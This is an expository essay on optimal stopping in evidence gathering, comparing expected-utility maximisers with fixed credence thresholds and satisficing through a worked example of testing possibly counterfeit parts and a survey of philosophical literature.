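The first two terms are the expected losses from installing the part now and from rejecting it now. The third is the cost of another test plus the loss the agent expects afterwards, averaged over the new credences p′ it might have.

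Suppose each test adds one unit of loss and "genuine" leads by two. Installing the part has an expected loss of 5.9 units, and rejecting it has one of 94.1. If the agent tests again and chooses well from then on, its expected loss is 3.4, so it tests. At a lead of three, installing has an expected loss of 1.5 units and testing again has one of 2.0, so it installs.

The agent should stop at the same lead however many tests it has already run. The agent can't recover the resources those tests used, and it now faces the same choices as an agent that reached the same credence sooner.

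### The best lead in the workshop

Two short calculations give the total expected loss for any lead k. At a lead of k, the odds on the favoured verdict are 4ᵏ to 1, so the chance of error is

e = 1/(1 + 4ᵏ).

Each test has an 80% chance of moving the lead one step towards the truth and a 20% chance of moving it one step away, for an average gain of 0.6 steps. When the agent stops, the lead is k steps towards the truth with probability 1 − e and k steps away with probability e, an average of k(1 − 2e) steps towards the truth. Dividing this by the average gain per test gives the expected number of tests, k(1 − 2e)/0.6. The total expected loss is 100e plus the expected loss from testing.

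| Lead at which the agent stops | Chance of error | Average number of tests | Total expected loss at 1 unit per test | Total expected loss at 0.01 units per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.0 | 21.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.9 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 4.8 | **6.4** | 1.59 |
| 4 | 0.39% | 6.6 | 7.0 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.098% | 8.3 | 8.4 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.024% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.124 |
| 7 | 0.006% | 11.7 | 11.7 | **0.123** |
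| 8 | 0.002% | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0.135 |

At one unit per test, the best lead is three, and the agent acts with a credence of 98.5%. Waiting for a lead of four would reduce the expected loss from errors by 1.1 units but require almost 1.8 more tests on average. At a hundredth of a unit per test, the best lead is seven, which gives a credence of 99.994%.

A maximiser therefore demands more certainty when evidence is cheaper, but the amount of testing grows much more slowly than the price falls. When tests become a hundred times cheaper, the agent runs about two and a half times as many. It also loses very little by stopping slightly too soon. With the cheap tests, stopping at a lead of six is almost exactly as good as stopping at a lead of seven.

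An agent that looked only one test ahead would stop too early. After the first test, it would value the next one at zero and act on a credence of 80%. Its total expected loss would be 21.0 units instead of 6.4. Continuing with the best policy after the first test would reduce its expected loss from 20 units to 5.4, including the units spent on the remaining tests. Programs that estimate only the value of the next query to save computation can make the same mistake.

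The best lead to act on can differ between the two verdicts. Suppose installing a counterfeit would wreck a machine and lose 1,000 units, while throwing away a genuine part still loses 100. At one unit per test, the best policy is to install the part at a lead of five for "genuine" (a credence of 99.9%) and reject it at a lead of three for "counterfeit".

### How much evidence a question deserves

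Heesen (2013), in *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?*, solved this problem for tests of any reliability. Let ε be the chance that a test is wrong, and let the stakes be the loss from a wrong decision divided by the price of a test. Starting from even odds, the agent should demand a lead of k + 1 in preference to k when the stakes exceed

gₖ = [(1 − ε)²ᵏ⁺¹ − ε²ᵏ⁺¹] / [(1 − 2ε)² × εᵏ × (1 − ε)ᵏ] + (2k + 1)/(1 − 2ε).

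He got this by subtracting the total expected loss at one lead from the total at the next and finding where the difference changes sign. For tests that are right 80% of the time, the formula gives these ranges.

| Loss from a wrong decision, as a multiple of the price of a test | Best lead |
|---|---|
| Up to 3.3 | 0 (decide without testing) |
| 3.3 to 13.75 | 1 |
| 13.75 to 44 | 2 |
| 44 to 154 | 3 |
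| 154 to 584 | 4 |
| 584 to 2,294 | 5 |
| 2,294 to 9,124 | 6 |
| 9,124 to 36,434 | 7 |

When the lead is already high, the stakes have to grow about fourfold to justify waiting for a lead one larger. Heesen also found that if the stakes are no more than 13, the agent should never take more than one observation, however reliable observations are. If the stakes are no more than 100, it should never wait for a lead of more than four. He concluded that only the most important questions merit extensive investigation, and that for many others a single piece of evidence or a guess is best.

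However, a small lead can take a lot of evidence to reach. If the workshop's tests were right only 60% of the time, the best lead at stakes of 100 would be four. The agent would need more than thirteen tests on average to reach it, and would still have a 16% chance of being wrong. With the better tests, it stops after about five, with a 1.5% chance of being wrong. The credence at which a maximiser should act therefore depends on the quality of the available evidence as well as the stakes.

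Heesen showed that prior evidence shifts the agent's starting point without changing its stopping points. Suppose the part comes from a supplier whose parts are genuine 16 times out of 17. The agent begins as if it had already seen two more favourable results than unfavourable ones. One favourable test is then enough for it to install the part, but it needs five more unfavourable results than favourable ones to reject it. If the supplier's record gave odds of 64 to 1 or better that the part was genuine, the agent would install it untested.

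Heesen's model assumes the agent knows how reliable its tests are. Adusumilli (2022), in *How to sample and when to stop sampling*, dropped a similar assumption for experiments that compare two treatments, such as two designs of a web page. The experimenter doesn't know how good either treatment is on average and wants to limit the worst-case regret, meaning the shortfall from what someone who knew the better treatment would achieve. The best rule is to stop when one treatment's total lead over the other (the average difference multiplied by the number of observations) passes a threshold set by the cost of sampling and the variability of the results. This rule closely resembles the one in the workshop.

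Stopping this way takes 40% fewer observations on average than fixing the number in advance, and chooses equally well in the worst case. In that worst case, the rule still picks the worse treatment about 23% of the time. Adusumilli questions procedures that fix the required confidence beforehand, because the treatments may differ so little that the choice hardly matters.

### Where the theorem fails

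Good's theorem depends on several assumptions, and the most obvious is that the evidence is free. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, points out that nobody has to read every review before buying a vacuum cleaner. Even free reviews take time to read. An agent can add a hidden cost like this to its calculation, as it adds the price of a test. Some exceptions to the theorem don't involve such a cost, although a common defence, which Wheeler describes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, holds that every supposed exception does.

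Sometimes learning changes the situation. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When asked whether he is sure it is dry, he says he lit it a little while ago to check. The check used up the match, just as a workshop that tests a part to destruction can no longer use that part.

Information can also hurt an agent when other people react to it. Wheeler discusses a game in which neither player knows which of two situations they are in, and each can expect a payoff of 2. If the second player learns the situation and the first player knows this, the first player changes strategy to guard against the second. The second player then gets at most 1.5 and would have done better to refuse the information.

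Neth's own objection applies to an agent acting alone. The proof assumes the agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule, and few agents have good grounds for that certainty. In one of his examples, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin whose bias she doesn't know. A small bet wins or loses $1, and a large one wins $2 or loses $10. If she sees the first toss land heads, the chance of heads on the second is two-thirds by Bayes' rule, so a small bet on heads gains 33 cents on average and a large one loses $2.

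Ann suspects, however, that she might overreact to the first toss, become about 90% confident of a repeat, and make the large bet. If she thinks the chance of this is more than one in seven, not looking has the higher expected utility. (At exactly 90%, the figure Neth uses, the two bets would seem equally good to her, so the example needs slightly more overconfidence.) Her doubt makes refusing rational even if she would always update correctly. Neth notes that AI agents can malfunction too, so the argument extends to them. An agent that might mistake repeated readings from one faulty gauge for independent tests has a similar reason to be wary of free readings.

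The remaining exceptions arise when an agent follows a rule other than maximising expected utility with a single credence for each claim. One such rule is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which allows an agent to give extra weight to bad outcomes. The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability, such as the square.

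The agent in the workshop now has to choose between installing the doubtful part, which still has even odds of working, and buying a certified replacement for 40 units. It can run one free test first, and an ordinary maximiser would do so. Without the test, it would buy the replacement and lose 40 units. With the test, it would install the part after a pass and buy the replacement after a fail. This gives a 40% chance of losing nothing, a 50% chance of losing 40 units and a 10% chance of losing 100, for an expected loss of 30.

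The risk-averse agent would make the same choices after each result. But before the test, it values the prospect at −100 + 0.9² × 60 + 0.4² × 40 = −45. That is worse than a certain loss of 40, so it refuses the free test and buys the replacement. Testing would expose it to a one-in-ten chance of installing a counterfeit, and it gives that chance more weight than an ordinary maximiser would. According to Neth, Buchak considers such refusals a serious drawback of her theory.

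Another exception arises when an agent can't put a single number on its credence. Wheeler gives the example of someone whose credence that Germany will win the next World Cup is anywhere from 10% to 90%. Before a fair coin is tossed, the person can either accept a bet or pay 50 cents to avoid it. The bet wins €1 if the coin and the team match (heads and a win, or tails and no win) and loses €1 otherwise. Before the toss, the chance of a match is exactly one-half, whatever Germany's chances are, so the bet breaks even on average and the person accepts it.

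Now suppose the person sees the coin land heads. The bet becomes a bet on Germany, and the chance of winning could be as low as 10%. If the person judges each option by its lowest expected value, the bet is worth −80 cents and paying 50 cents looks better. The same happens if the coin lands tails. Because the person can foresee this, they would rather not see the coin.

Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, showed that Good's theorem doesn't hold for imprecise credences under the plausible rules for choosing with them. In certain cases, some of these rules require the agent to avoid free evidence, while others only allow this. Bradley and Steele prefer the second kind.

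The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, where an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with $1,000 in plain view. A good predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone. An evidential agent takes only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. Skyrms argues that such an agent would refuse a free look inside, because it knows that after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty.

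Some philosophers think there is reason to reject any decision rule that leads an agent to refuse free evidence. Neth answers that expected utility theory also leads an agent to refuse it when the agent doubts its own future reasoning. If he is right, the refusal alone can't show that the other rules are irrational.

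## Acting once the probability of being right is high enough

To work out when to stop testing, a maximiser has to know how bad a mistake would be and what resources each test uses. An agent with a credence threshold needs only its current credence and a fixed number, and it acts as soon as its credence reaches that number.

The agent doesn't consider what resources the next test would use, whether the result could change its decision, or how it arrived at its credence. It treats a 96% credence based on one supplier's claim the same as one based on a dozen measurements, though the first would probably fall much further after a contrary result. The stakes affect its behaviour only if whoever set the threshold took them into account.

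### The threshold for a single act

Suppose the agent can get no more evidence and has to act on a claim or leave it alone. Compared with doing nothing, acting gains G if the claim is true and loses L if it is false. If the agent's credence in the claim is p, the expected gain from acting is

p × G − (1 − p) × L.

This is positive when p × (G + L) is greater than L, so the agent should act when

p > L/(L + G).

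The threshold for belief, W/(R + W), comes from the same calculation, with the value of a true belief (R) in place of G and the harm of a false one (W) in place of L. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two, so if a mistake loses nine times what success gains, it is 90%.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, considers whether to skate on a lake when the ice may be too thin. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, the threshold is 50%, so a skater who is 80% sure the ice will hold should try it. If the soaking is nine times as bad as the skating is good, the threshold rises to 90%, and the same skater should stay off the ice.

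In the workshop, the alternative to installing the doubtful part might be a certified replacement that loses the agent 40 units. Installing the doubtful part then saves 40 units if it is genuine. If it is counterfeit, the agent loses 100 units instead of 40, a difference of 60. The threshold probability that the part is genuine is therefore 60/(60 + 40), or 60%. At even odds the agent should buy the replacement, but one favourable test raises the probability to 80%, so the agent should then install the doubtful part.

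The threshold can also be tiny. Jeffrey considered whether to look for knowledge that may be unobtainable. He valued the knowledge at 1,000 units, for amusement, and found it rational to look even at a probability of 0.001. If wasted effort loses one unit, the formula gives the same result, because the threshold is 1/1,001, just under 0.001.

The formula L/(L + G) gives the credence above which acting is better than not acting, but it doesn't determine when an agent should stop gathering evidence. In the case where installing a counterfeit loses 1,000 units and throwing away a genuine part loses 100, installing the part is better than rejecting it once the agent's credence that it is genuine passes 1,000/1,100, or about 91%. Yet when each test used one unit, the best policy was to wait for 99.9%. L/(L + G) is therefore the lowest sensible threshold, and an agent that can gather more evidence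 at little loss should set a higher one.

### A 95% rule in the workshop

With the original stakes, a mistake in either direction loses 100 units. With a 95% threshold, the agent always waits for a lead of three, which takes 4.85 tests on average, however much each test uses up.

| Loss per test | Total expected loss with a 95% threshold | Best lead | Total expected loss at the best lead |
|---|---|---|---|
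| 0.01 | 1.59 | 7 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 5 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 3 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 50 | 1 | 30 |

At one unit per test, the fixed threshold happens to be optimal. At 0.01 units per test, it is far too low, and the agent loses about thirteen times as much as it needs to. At ten units per test, the agent loses 50 units on average, nearly all of them on testing. It would do equally well by guessing without testing, and much better by running one test and acting on the result.

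The 95% threshold is the best choice when each test uses between about 0.65 and 2.3 units. This range is fairly wide, so someone setting a threshold for one kind of job can misjudge how many units a test uses quite badly without doing harm.

Changing the threshold affects the agent's behaviour only if it changes the lead the agent needs before stopping. Thresholds of 95% and 98% produce the same behaviour because both require a lead of three. But if the workshop lowers the threshold from 95% to 94%, the agent will stop at a lead of two, and its chance of error will rise from 1.5% to 5.9%.

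The agent also doesn't adjust to poor evidence. If the tests were right only 60% of the time, it would need a lead of eight to pass 95%, which would take about 37 tests on average. At one unit per test, its expected total loss would be about 41 units, compared with about 30 if it acted on a lead of four.

### How a threshold fails

If the threshold is below L/(L + G), the agent acts when it should expect to do harm. If installing a counterfeit part would lose 1,000 units, an agent with an 80% threshold still installs the part after one favourable test. Its expected loss is 200 units, compared with 80 if it rejected the part.

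A threshold can also be too low because the agent's initial confidence already exceeds it. Suppose a mistake in either direction loses 100 units, and the part comes from a supplier whose parts are genuine 16 times out of 17. An agent with a 90% threshold will install the part without testing it and expect to lose 5.9 units. At one unit per test, an agent that tested the part and chose well from then on would expect to lose 3.4 units.

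In the workshop, an agent that demands 100% credence will never act, and one that demands 95% may never act either if its tests share a flaw. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the gauge is stuck and passes every part. Three passes in a row raise the agent's credence that the part is genuine to 84%, but further passes lower it, to 66% after ten. A working gauge would probably have failed even a genuine part at least once by then, so ten straight passes suggest that the gauge is stuck. If it is, the agent's credence will drift back towards 50% and the testing will never end. The agent needs another way to stop, such as a limit on the number of tests.

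An agent may also reach the threshold by choosing sources that are likely to raise its credence. Suppose it asks the supplier for three satisfied customers and treats each recommendation as an independent test that is right 80% of the time. Its credence rises from 50% to 98.5%. But if the supplier could have found three satisfied customers whether or not this part was genuine, the recommendations provide no evidence and the credence should have stayed at 50%. The agent then estimates its expected loss at 1.5 units when the correct estimate is 50.

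An agent that allows for how it chose its sources is much safer. Pettigrew discusses Julia Staffel's example of a detective who reads all the evidence against one suspect before turning to the evidence against another. Pettigrew argues that the first file need not raise her credence in the first suspect's guilt, because she learns both what the file contains and that this is what her team found. If she expected a thick file and gets a thin one, her credence should fall.

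### Clifford's shipowner and James's reply

*The Ethics of Belief* (1877), by the mathematician William Clifford, contains the best-known example of someone who talks himself into enough confidence to act. A shipowner is about to send an old ship to sea with emigrants aboard. He suspects that it needs an expensive overhaul, but he reminds himself of all the storms it has survived, puts his trust in Providence and dismisses his suspicions about the builders. He comes to believe sincerely that the ship is safe and lets it sail, and it sinks.

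Clifford held the shipowner guilty of the deaths. He thought the man would have been just as guilty if the ship had come home, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford concluded that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

The threshold formula accounts for only part of what the shipowner did wrong. If skipping the overhaul gains one unit and a wreck loses 1,000, he should send the ship out only if he is more than 99.9% sure it is safe, and a fair look at his evidence would have left him much less sure than that. But if he had talked himself into a credence of 99.99%, sending it out would satisfy the formula. Clifford's principle covers this case because it concerns how a person formed a belief.

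Clifford thought the shipowner had a duty to have the ship examined before she sailed, but that doing so didn't leave him free to believe what he liked. Someone who already holds a belief, or wants to hold it, can't investigate it as fairly as someone in real doubt.

Clifford never specified how much evidence is sufficient. He applied his principle even to trivial beliefs, arguing that careless believing makes people credulous and that a credulous society loses the habit of testing things. He gave little evidence for this psychological claim. He also thought people often have a duty to act even on probabilities too weak to justify belief, because acting gets them the evidence that may justify belief later.

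In *The Will To Believe* (1897), James answered that a person who leaves a question open also takes a risk, that of missing the truth. He argued that people may let their "passional nature" settle a question that they can't settle on intellectual grounds, provided the choice is living, forced and momentous. A choice is living if both answers seem possible to the person, and forced if the person can't avoid choosing. It is momentous if the opportunity is unique, the stakes are significant and the decision is hard to reverse, as with an invitation to join a polar expedition.

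The formula for belief accounts for James's worry about missing truths. If a person sees harm in false beliefs and no value in true ones, R is 0 and the threshold W/(R + W) is 1, so they should believe only what is certain. Anyone who accepts a lower threshold gives some weight to the risk of missing a truth.

But James's permission is of little use to the workshop agent. While it still has tests to run, it can settle the question by evidence. Once it has no tests left, it can compare expected losses, which already include the 100 units it would lose by rejecting a genuine part. It would need something like a passional nature only to break an exact tie between those losses.

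### A vaccine for children or for monkeys

Neither Clifford nor James gave a way to set the threshold. Rudner tied it to the seriousness of a mistake, and he noticed that scientists often rely on convention instead. Statisticians in his day mostly used significance levels of 5%, 1% or 0.3%, and he quoted a textbook's remark that there was "nothing sacred" about these values. A 5% significance level limits how often a test rejects a true hypothesis, so it is not the same as a credence of 95%. But anyone who uses one conventional level for every question still has the same problem as the agent with a fixed threshold. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the problem in this form.

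Philosophers now call his reasoning the argument from inductive risk. According to Henschen's *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, the argument concludes that if a scientist's work includes accepting or rejecting hypotheses, it also includes making value judgements.

Jeffrey denied that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose they test a batch of polio vaccine and have to decide whether to accept that it is free of active virus. The hypothesis doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children or pet monkeys. If a mistake with a monkey would be nine times as bad as a successful inoculation is good, the veterinarian's threshold for using the vaccine is 90%. If a mistake with a child would be 9,999 times as bad, the physician's is 99.99%. If the probability is 99%, accepting the hypothesis would mislead the physician, and rejecting it would mislead the veterinarian.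 Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report the probability and let each of them decide.

Rudner argued that reporting a probability already involves accepting a hypothesis. Jeffrey replied that it is not scientists' job to accept that hypothesis or any other. He admitted that his view faced serious difficulties. It requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence confirms hypotheses, and it differs greatly from ordinary practice, since physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them.

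Jeffrey's reply works well for the decision to use the vaccine but less well for the decision to stop testing it. The laboratory has to choose how many samples to examine before it reports a probability, and the best number depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the vaccine is for children, the laboratory should probably test more samples.

Letting the stakes set the standard of evidence is different from treating them as evidence. Elliott (2011) describes the difference between values that only influence how much evidence a claim requires and values that serve as reasons to accept it. A laboratory that tests more samples because children will receive the vaccine uses values in the first way. Clifford's shipowner used them in the second way, since he took the expense of an overhaul as a reason to believe that the ship was sound.

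### When the stakes change what a person knows

Some philosophers think the stakes affect what a person knows, as well as what they should do. *Why Double-Check?* (Woodard, 2022) discusses Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath's principle that someone knows a claim only if it is rational for them to act as if it were true.

In one of her examples, a traveller believes with 90% confidence that the Manhattan train leaves from platform A rather than platform B. The wrong train would lose him 20 units, and a conclusive check would use one. Going straight to platform A has an expected loss of two units, so he should check. But if he took it for granted that the train leaves from A, he would see no point in checking, so on this view he doesn't know which platform is right. To know, he would need a credence of at least 95%, where the expected loss from not checking falls to one unit. If the wrong train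 would lose him only five units, the threshold would fall to 80%, and the principle would no longer rule out his knowing.

Critics object that this makes knowledge too unstable, because a person can lose it when the stakes rise even though their evidence stays the same. Jessica Brown raises another problem with the example of a surgeon who knows she is to remove the patient's left kidney, yet ought to check the chart before operating. A defender of the stakes-sensitive view seems forced to deny either that she knows or that she ought to check. *Inquiry*, a book chapter that defends such a view, concedes that neither answer has been particularly successful.

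An agent that acts on its credences can leave this dispute unresolved. If a part is 98.5% likely to be genuine and the workshop moves it to a far more valuable machine, both sides can agree that the agent should test the part again, even though they disagree about whether the agent still knows that it is genuine.

### Beliefs that are good enough

Pils applies a threshold to the methods people use to form beliefs. He holds that a person can be justified in using a good enough method even when they know of a better one. This distinguishes his theory from Simon's, which is a response to limited information.

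Pils's main example is a shopper who wonders whether there are eggs at home. Her memory is 90% reliable, yesterday's shopping list 95%, a phone call to her daughter 99%, and a trip home 99.9%. Pils thinks memory alone isn't good enough, because she can easily look at the list. Either the list or the phone call will do, and going home would be excessive. If she were cooking for important guests, the list might no longer be enough. Another shopper, whose list is only 90% reliable, may rely on it because his next best option takes much more effort. The threshold therefore depends on both the stakes and how easily a person can use a more reliable source.

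One objection is that two methods can both be good enough and still support opposite beliefs. A person could then believe something on weekdays by one method and deny it at weekends by the other, with no change in the evidence. Pils accepts that his theory allows some switching, but he limits it. Credences should still follow the evidence, and a person needs a practical reason to use the less reliable method. Once the shopper has phoned her daughter and heard that there are no eggs, she can't go back to trusting the list, because that would save her no effort.

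Pils also points out that a maximising theory would permit conflicting beliefs if two methods tied for best. That reply is weaker, since exact ties are probably rare and good-enough methods are common.

### Checking the stove again

The debate about double-checking concerns someone who is already likely enough to be right to act. In *Checking Again*, Friedman (2019) describes a person who turns off the stove, looks at the dial before leaving, comes back to feel the burner, phones a neighbour, and then asks a friend to check as well. Each check adds evidence, but checking this many times obviously wastes time, and Friedman argues that it is also a mistake by the standards of good belief.

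Her argument depends on her view that anyone who is really inquiring into a question has suspended judgement on it, which is why it sounds odd to claim to know who won an election and also to be curious about who won. But suspending judgement isn't always reasonable. Someone getting soaked in a thunderstorm should not be agnostic about whether it is raining. If each check of the stove strengthens the evidence, the person will eventually have too much evidence to suspend judgement reasonably. Any further check then requires them to suspend judgement when the evidence doesn't justify it.

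Friedman allows that double-checking once is often fine, even for someone who knows the answer. She doesn't say after how many checks a person should stop, and she thinks the number may vary with the stakes. She also doesn't object to receiving more evidence. If the building's superintendent happens to call and mention that the stove is off, the person can listen and become more confident.

Woodard argues that inquiry does not require suspended judgement. A student who solves an equation may know the answer and still substitute it back into the equation to check it. Biologists who have seen dense bodies in blood platelets with a light microscope may look again with an electron microscope, which works by a different physical process and is prone to different errors. According to Woodard, people can check what they know to become certain, to make their confidence more stable or to guard against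 another kind of mistake. She agrees with Friedman that checking eventually becomes irrational.

Others look for a middle or stronger position. In *Inquiring and Making Sure*, Haziza (2023) argues that people who double-check are still aiming at knowledge, because they are making sure that they know. In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check*, Palmira holds that people ought to double-check whenever they get evidence about the reliability of their own thinking.

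Friedman's objection has little force against an agent that works only with credences. The workshop agent can run another test while holding a credence of 98.5%, without suspending judgement. Friedman thinks her argument could be extended to a checker whose confidence drops before each new check, but the workshop agent's credence changes only when it gets a result.

Pettigrew judges double-checking by its expected utility, like any other choice. In an example he takes from Woodard, a traveller packed a bottle of hot sauce three days ago. Seeing it go into the bag might have justified a credence of 99% that it was there, but the memory might now support only 90%. A traveller with a 95% threshold would have been right to stop checking on the first day but would now have to look in the bag again.

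His approach also explains why a different kind of check is often more useful than repeating the same one. After three passes on the gauge that may be stuck, the agent's credence is 84%. A fourth pass would lower it to 82%, while a pass on a second gauge that the agent knows to be sound, and that is right 80% of the time, would raise it to just over 95%.

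## Whether satisficing is maximising with the costs counted

An agent with a fixed threshold doesn't consider the resources the next test will use, but the person who set the threshold may have weighed them carefully. Satisficing could then be maximising with the calculation done in advance. Slote (2009), in *Two Views of Satisficing*, reports that many economists and philosophers hold a similar view, that seeking less than the best makes sense only as part of a larger effort to maximise.

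### A maximiser with an aspiration level

A maximiser that counts the time, money and thought a search takes will usually stop before it has found the best option, so its behaviour looks like satisficing.

*Rationality within Reason* (Schmidtz, 1992) gives a formula for this "more subtle" kind of optimising. The searcher multiplies the chance of finding a better option by what finding it would be worth, and stops when the cost of looking further is greater than the result.

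Suppose the workshop has an endless supply of candidate parts, each equally likely to last any time up to 10,000 hours. Every 100 hours of life is worth one unit. An inspection reveals exactly how long a part will last and uses 12.5 units. If the agent holds a part that will last 5,000 hours, the next one has an even chance of lasting longer, by 2,500 hours on average if it does. The expected gain from another inspection is therefore 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 units, exactly what the inspection uses. So the agent should keep inspecting until it finds a part that will last at least 5,000 hours.

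The maximiser thus takes the first part that lasts at least 5,000 hours, as a satisficer with that aspiration level would. The best evidence for the reduction is that many optimal search rules have this form. Simon's house seller compares each offer with an acceptance price, and Wald's test stops when the likelihood ratio reaches a limit.

Schmidtz accepts much of the argument. He distinguishes making one part of life go as well as possible from making life as a whole go well, and he thinks the whole often goes better if we satisfice in the parts. Someone looking for a house, for example, has other things to do. One philosopher he knew listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to take the first that had 85% of them, and he bought the first house he saw because it met that standard. Schmidtz concludes that satisficing can have only instrumental value, because it means giving up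 the chance of something better, and a person needs a reason to do that.

He still denies that the two rules are the same. In a cafeteria, a satisficer takes the first adequate meal, while a maximiser keeps looking until the line ends or time runs out. They may choose the same meal, but for different reasons and using different information. In the workshop, the satisficer needs to know only how long the part in front of it will last. The maximiser also needs to know how long other parts are likely to last and the resources an inspection uses.

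### Costs that the agent doesn't know

Simon replied that agents generally lack the extra information this reduction requires. They don't know the costs of search, and they have no weights for putting different kinds of payoff on one scale.

The reply is stronger in some settings than in others. Byron, in *Satisficing and Maximizing*, gives the example of a racetrack, where the odds supply the probabilities. A $10 bet at 4 to 1 has a 20% chance of returning $50, so it is worth $10 on average. Schmidtz instead imagines choosing between fighting for a cause and staying with a family that needs him. He could invent probabilities and utilities, but he sees no reason to trust the formula when he has only "question marks" to put into it.

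But not knowing the costs is not always a serious obstacle. In the workshop's tests for counterfeits, the same stopping point was best over a wide range of prices, so a rough idea of the price was enough to find it.

The lack of a common scale is harder to overcome, because without one the agent has no single total to maximise. The agent can still satisfice by setting a separate aspiration level for each kind of payoff, such as salary and climate when choosing between two jobs.

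*We Are Optimizers* defends the reduction of satisficing to optimising by lowering the standard for optimising. It argues that earlier writers left Simon's charge unanswered because they equated optimising with an impossible ideal or with maximising expected utility, and that an optimal decision need not be perfect. This makes it easier to count satisficers as optimisers, but less informative to do so. If every sensible place to stop counts as optimal, knowing that an agent is an optimiser does little to help predict where it will stop.

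Simon left some room for reducing satisficing to maximising. He allowed that an agent might adjust its aspiration level rationally, and he thought that judging which of two procedures is more rational usually requires a broader criterion that covers both. Maximising with the costs counted could be that criterion. An engineer could use it to judge a satisficing agent's threshold even though the agent never calculates a cost.

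### Deciding how long to deliberate

Even if the agent knows the costs, working out where to stop takes effort. Schmidtz gives the example of a toothpaste shopper who could try to find the exact point at which comparing more brands stops being worthwhile. To find it, the shopper might need to know how likely an untried brand is to be better, and toothpaste doesn't matter enough to justify finding out. The shopper could first decide how much effort to put into finding the stopping point, but that decision takes effort too, and so does deciding how long to spend on it.

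The same problem arises in the workshop if the price of an inspection falls from 12.5 units to 2. The best aspiration level rises to 8,000 hours, and an agent that keeps the old level of 5,000 does 9 units worse on average. If finding the new level would take more than 9 units of effort, the agent should keep the old one. But it can't know that the gain is 9 units until it has done most of that work.

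A natural objection is that the agent needs only a rough idea of when to stop searching. Schmidtz replies that this is his point, since someone who accepts a stopping point close enough to the best is already satisficing.

In practice, the regress matters most for decisions that come up once. A workshop that buys 1,000 parts a year would gain about 9,000 units from the better level, so calculating it once for all of them would be worth an engineer's time. The regress shows that an agent can't calculate every one of its stopping points, but the uncalculated ones could come from habit or a time limit instead of an aspiration level.

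Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, tried to put the price of thinking into the calculation itself. Their agent begins with a probability p₀(x) of choosing each option x without further thought. It then moves to new probabilities p(x) that maximise

Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)].

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far thinking has moved the agent from its initial tendencies, and 1/β is the utility subtracted for each unit of that movement. In the solution, p(x) is proportional to p₀(x) × e^(βU(x)).

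Suppose the agent starts with no preference between two options, one of which is 10 units better. It picks the better option 73% of the time if the price is 10 units, and 99% of the time if the price is 2 units. As the price falls towards zero, the agent becomes an ordinary maximiser.

The formula doesn't fully escape the regress, because finding the best probabilities is also a problem to solve. Ortega and Braun compare their agent to a thermodynamic machine, and a gas reaches equilibrium without solving any equations. An agent might likewise follow the formula without calculating it, but its designer would still have to choose β.

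Sometimes there is no best stopping point. Schmidtz borrows John Pollock's example of an immortal whose bottle of wine improves so fast that waiting one more day is always better. Drinking it on New Year's Eve is reasonable, because picking some day is better than never drinking it, but the immortal can't justify choosing that day over the next. A maximiser with unlimited free tests would also have to pick its stopping point arbitrarily.

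### Taking less when more is free

The philosopher Michael Slote went further than Simon. Schmidtz discusses Slote's example of a house seller who accepts a good offer at once because he doesn't want more, although waiting a few days for a higher one would carry no cost or risk. If this choice is rational, satisficing can't always be reduced to maximising with the costs counted, because the seller has no costs.

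Schmidtz thinks it isn't rational for a person to take the worse option while recognising that another is clearly better. If a seller receives satisfactory offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same time and prefers the larger, the seller can't justify taking the smaller by saying it is satisfactory, because the larger is too. Whatever makes the larger offer better is a reason to take it, as Philip Pettit had argued against satisficing in 1984. Schmidtz also distrusts the intuition that the seller in Slote's example is being reasonable. Turning down a good offer is risky in real housing markets, and that risk may influence people's judgement even when the example rules it out.

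Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, argues that the two sides have partly been talking about different things. Even critics such as Byron allow someone to take less of one good to get the most of another. People may also turn down the better option for a competing reason, such as that it would violate somebody's rights or hurt their own family. Tucker doesn't count them as satisficers, because a satisficer in his strict sense aims at "good enough" purely for its own sake. He finds that almost every published defence of satisficing, including Slote's, supports only choices made for competing reasons.

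In ethics, satisficing became the view that an act is permissible if its outcome is good enough. Ben Bradley objected in 2006 that this allows pointless losses. Suppose the agent has a part that will last 8,000 hours and files it down so that it will last only 5,000. The filing takes effort and makes the outcome worse, but the view permits it because the outcome still reaches the aspiration level.

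Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, answers Bradley by limiting how much burden the agent must bear instead of how much good it must do. He measures burden by the willpower it takes. An act is permissible only if every alternative with a better outcome is both unacceptably burdensome and more burdensome than the act itself. Leaving the part alone has a better outcome than filing it and takes less effort, so the rule forbids the filing.

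In *When Enough Is Not Enough*, Weber (2025) objects to any fixed limit on the burdens morality can demand. Below the limit, a person would have to accept a much heavier burden for a tiny gain. Above it, someone stuck on a railway track would be allowed to blow up a crowded train to avoid being hit. Weber would require the heavier burden only when the ratio of extra good to extra burden reaches a set threshold. If the threshold is 5, a person must accept three more units of burden to produce 20 more units of good, but need not do so to produce 10.

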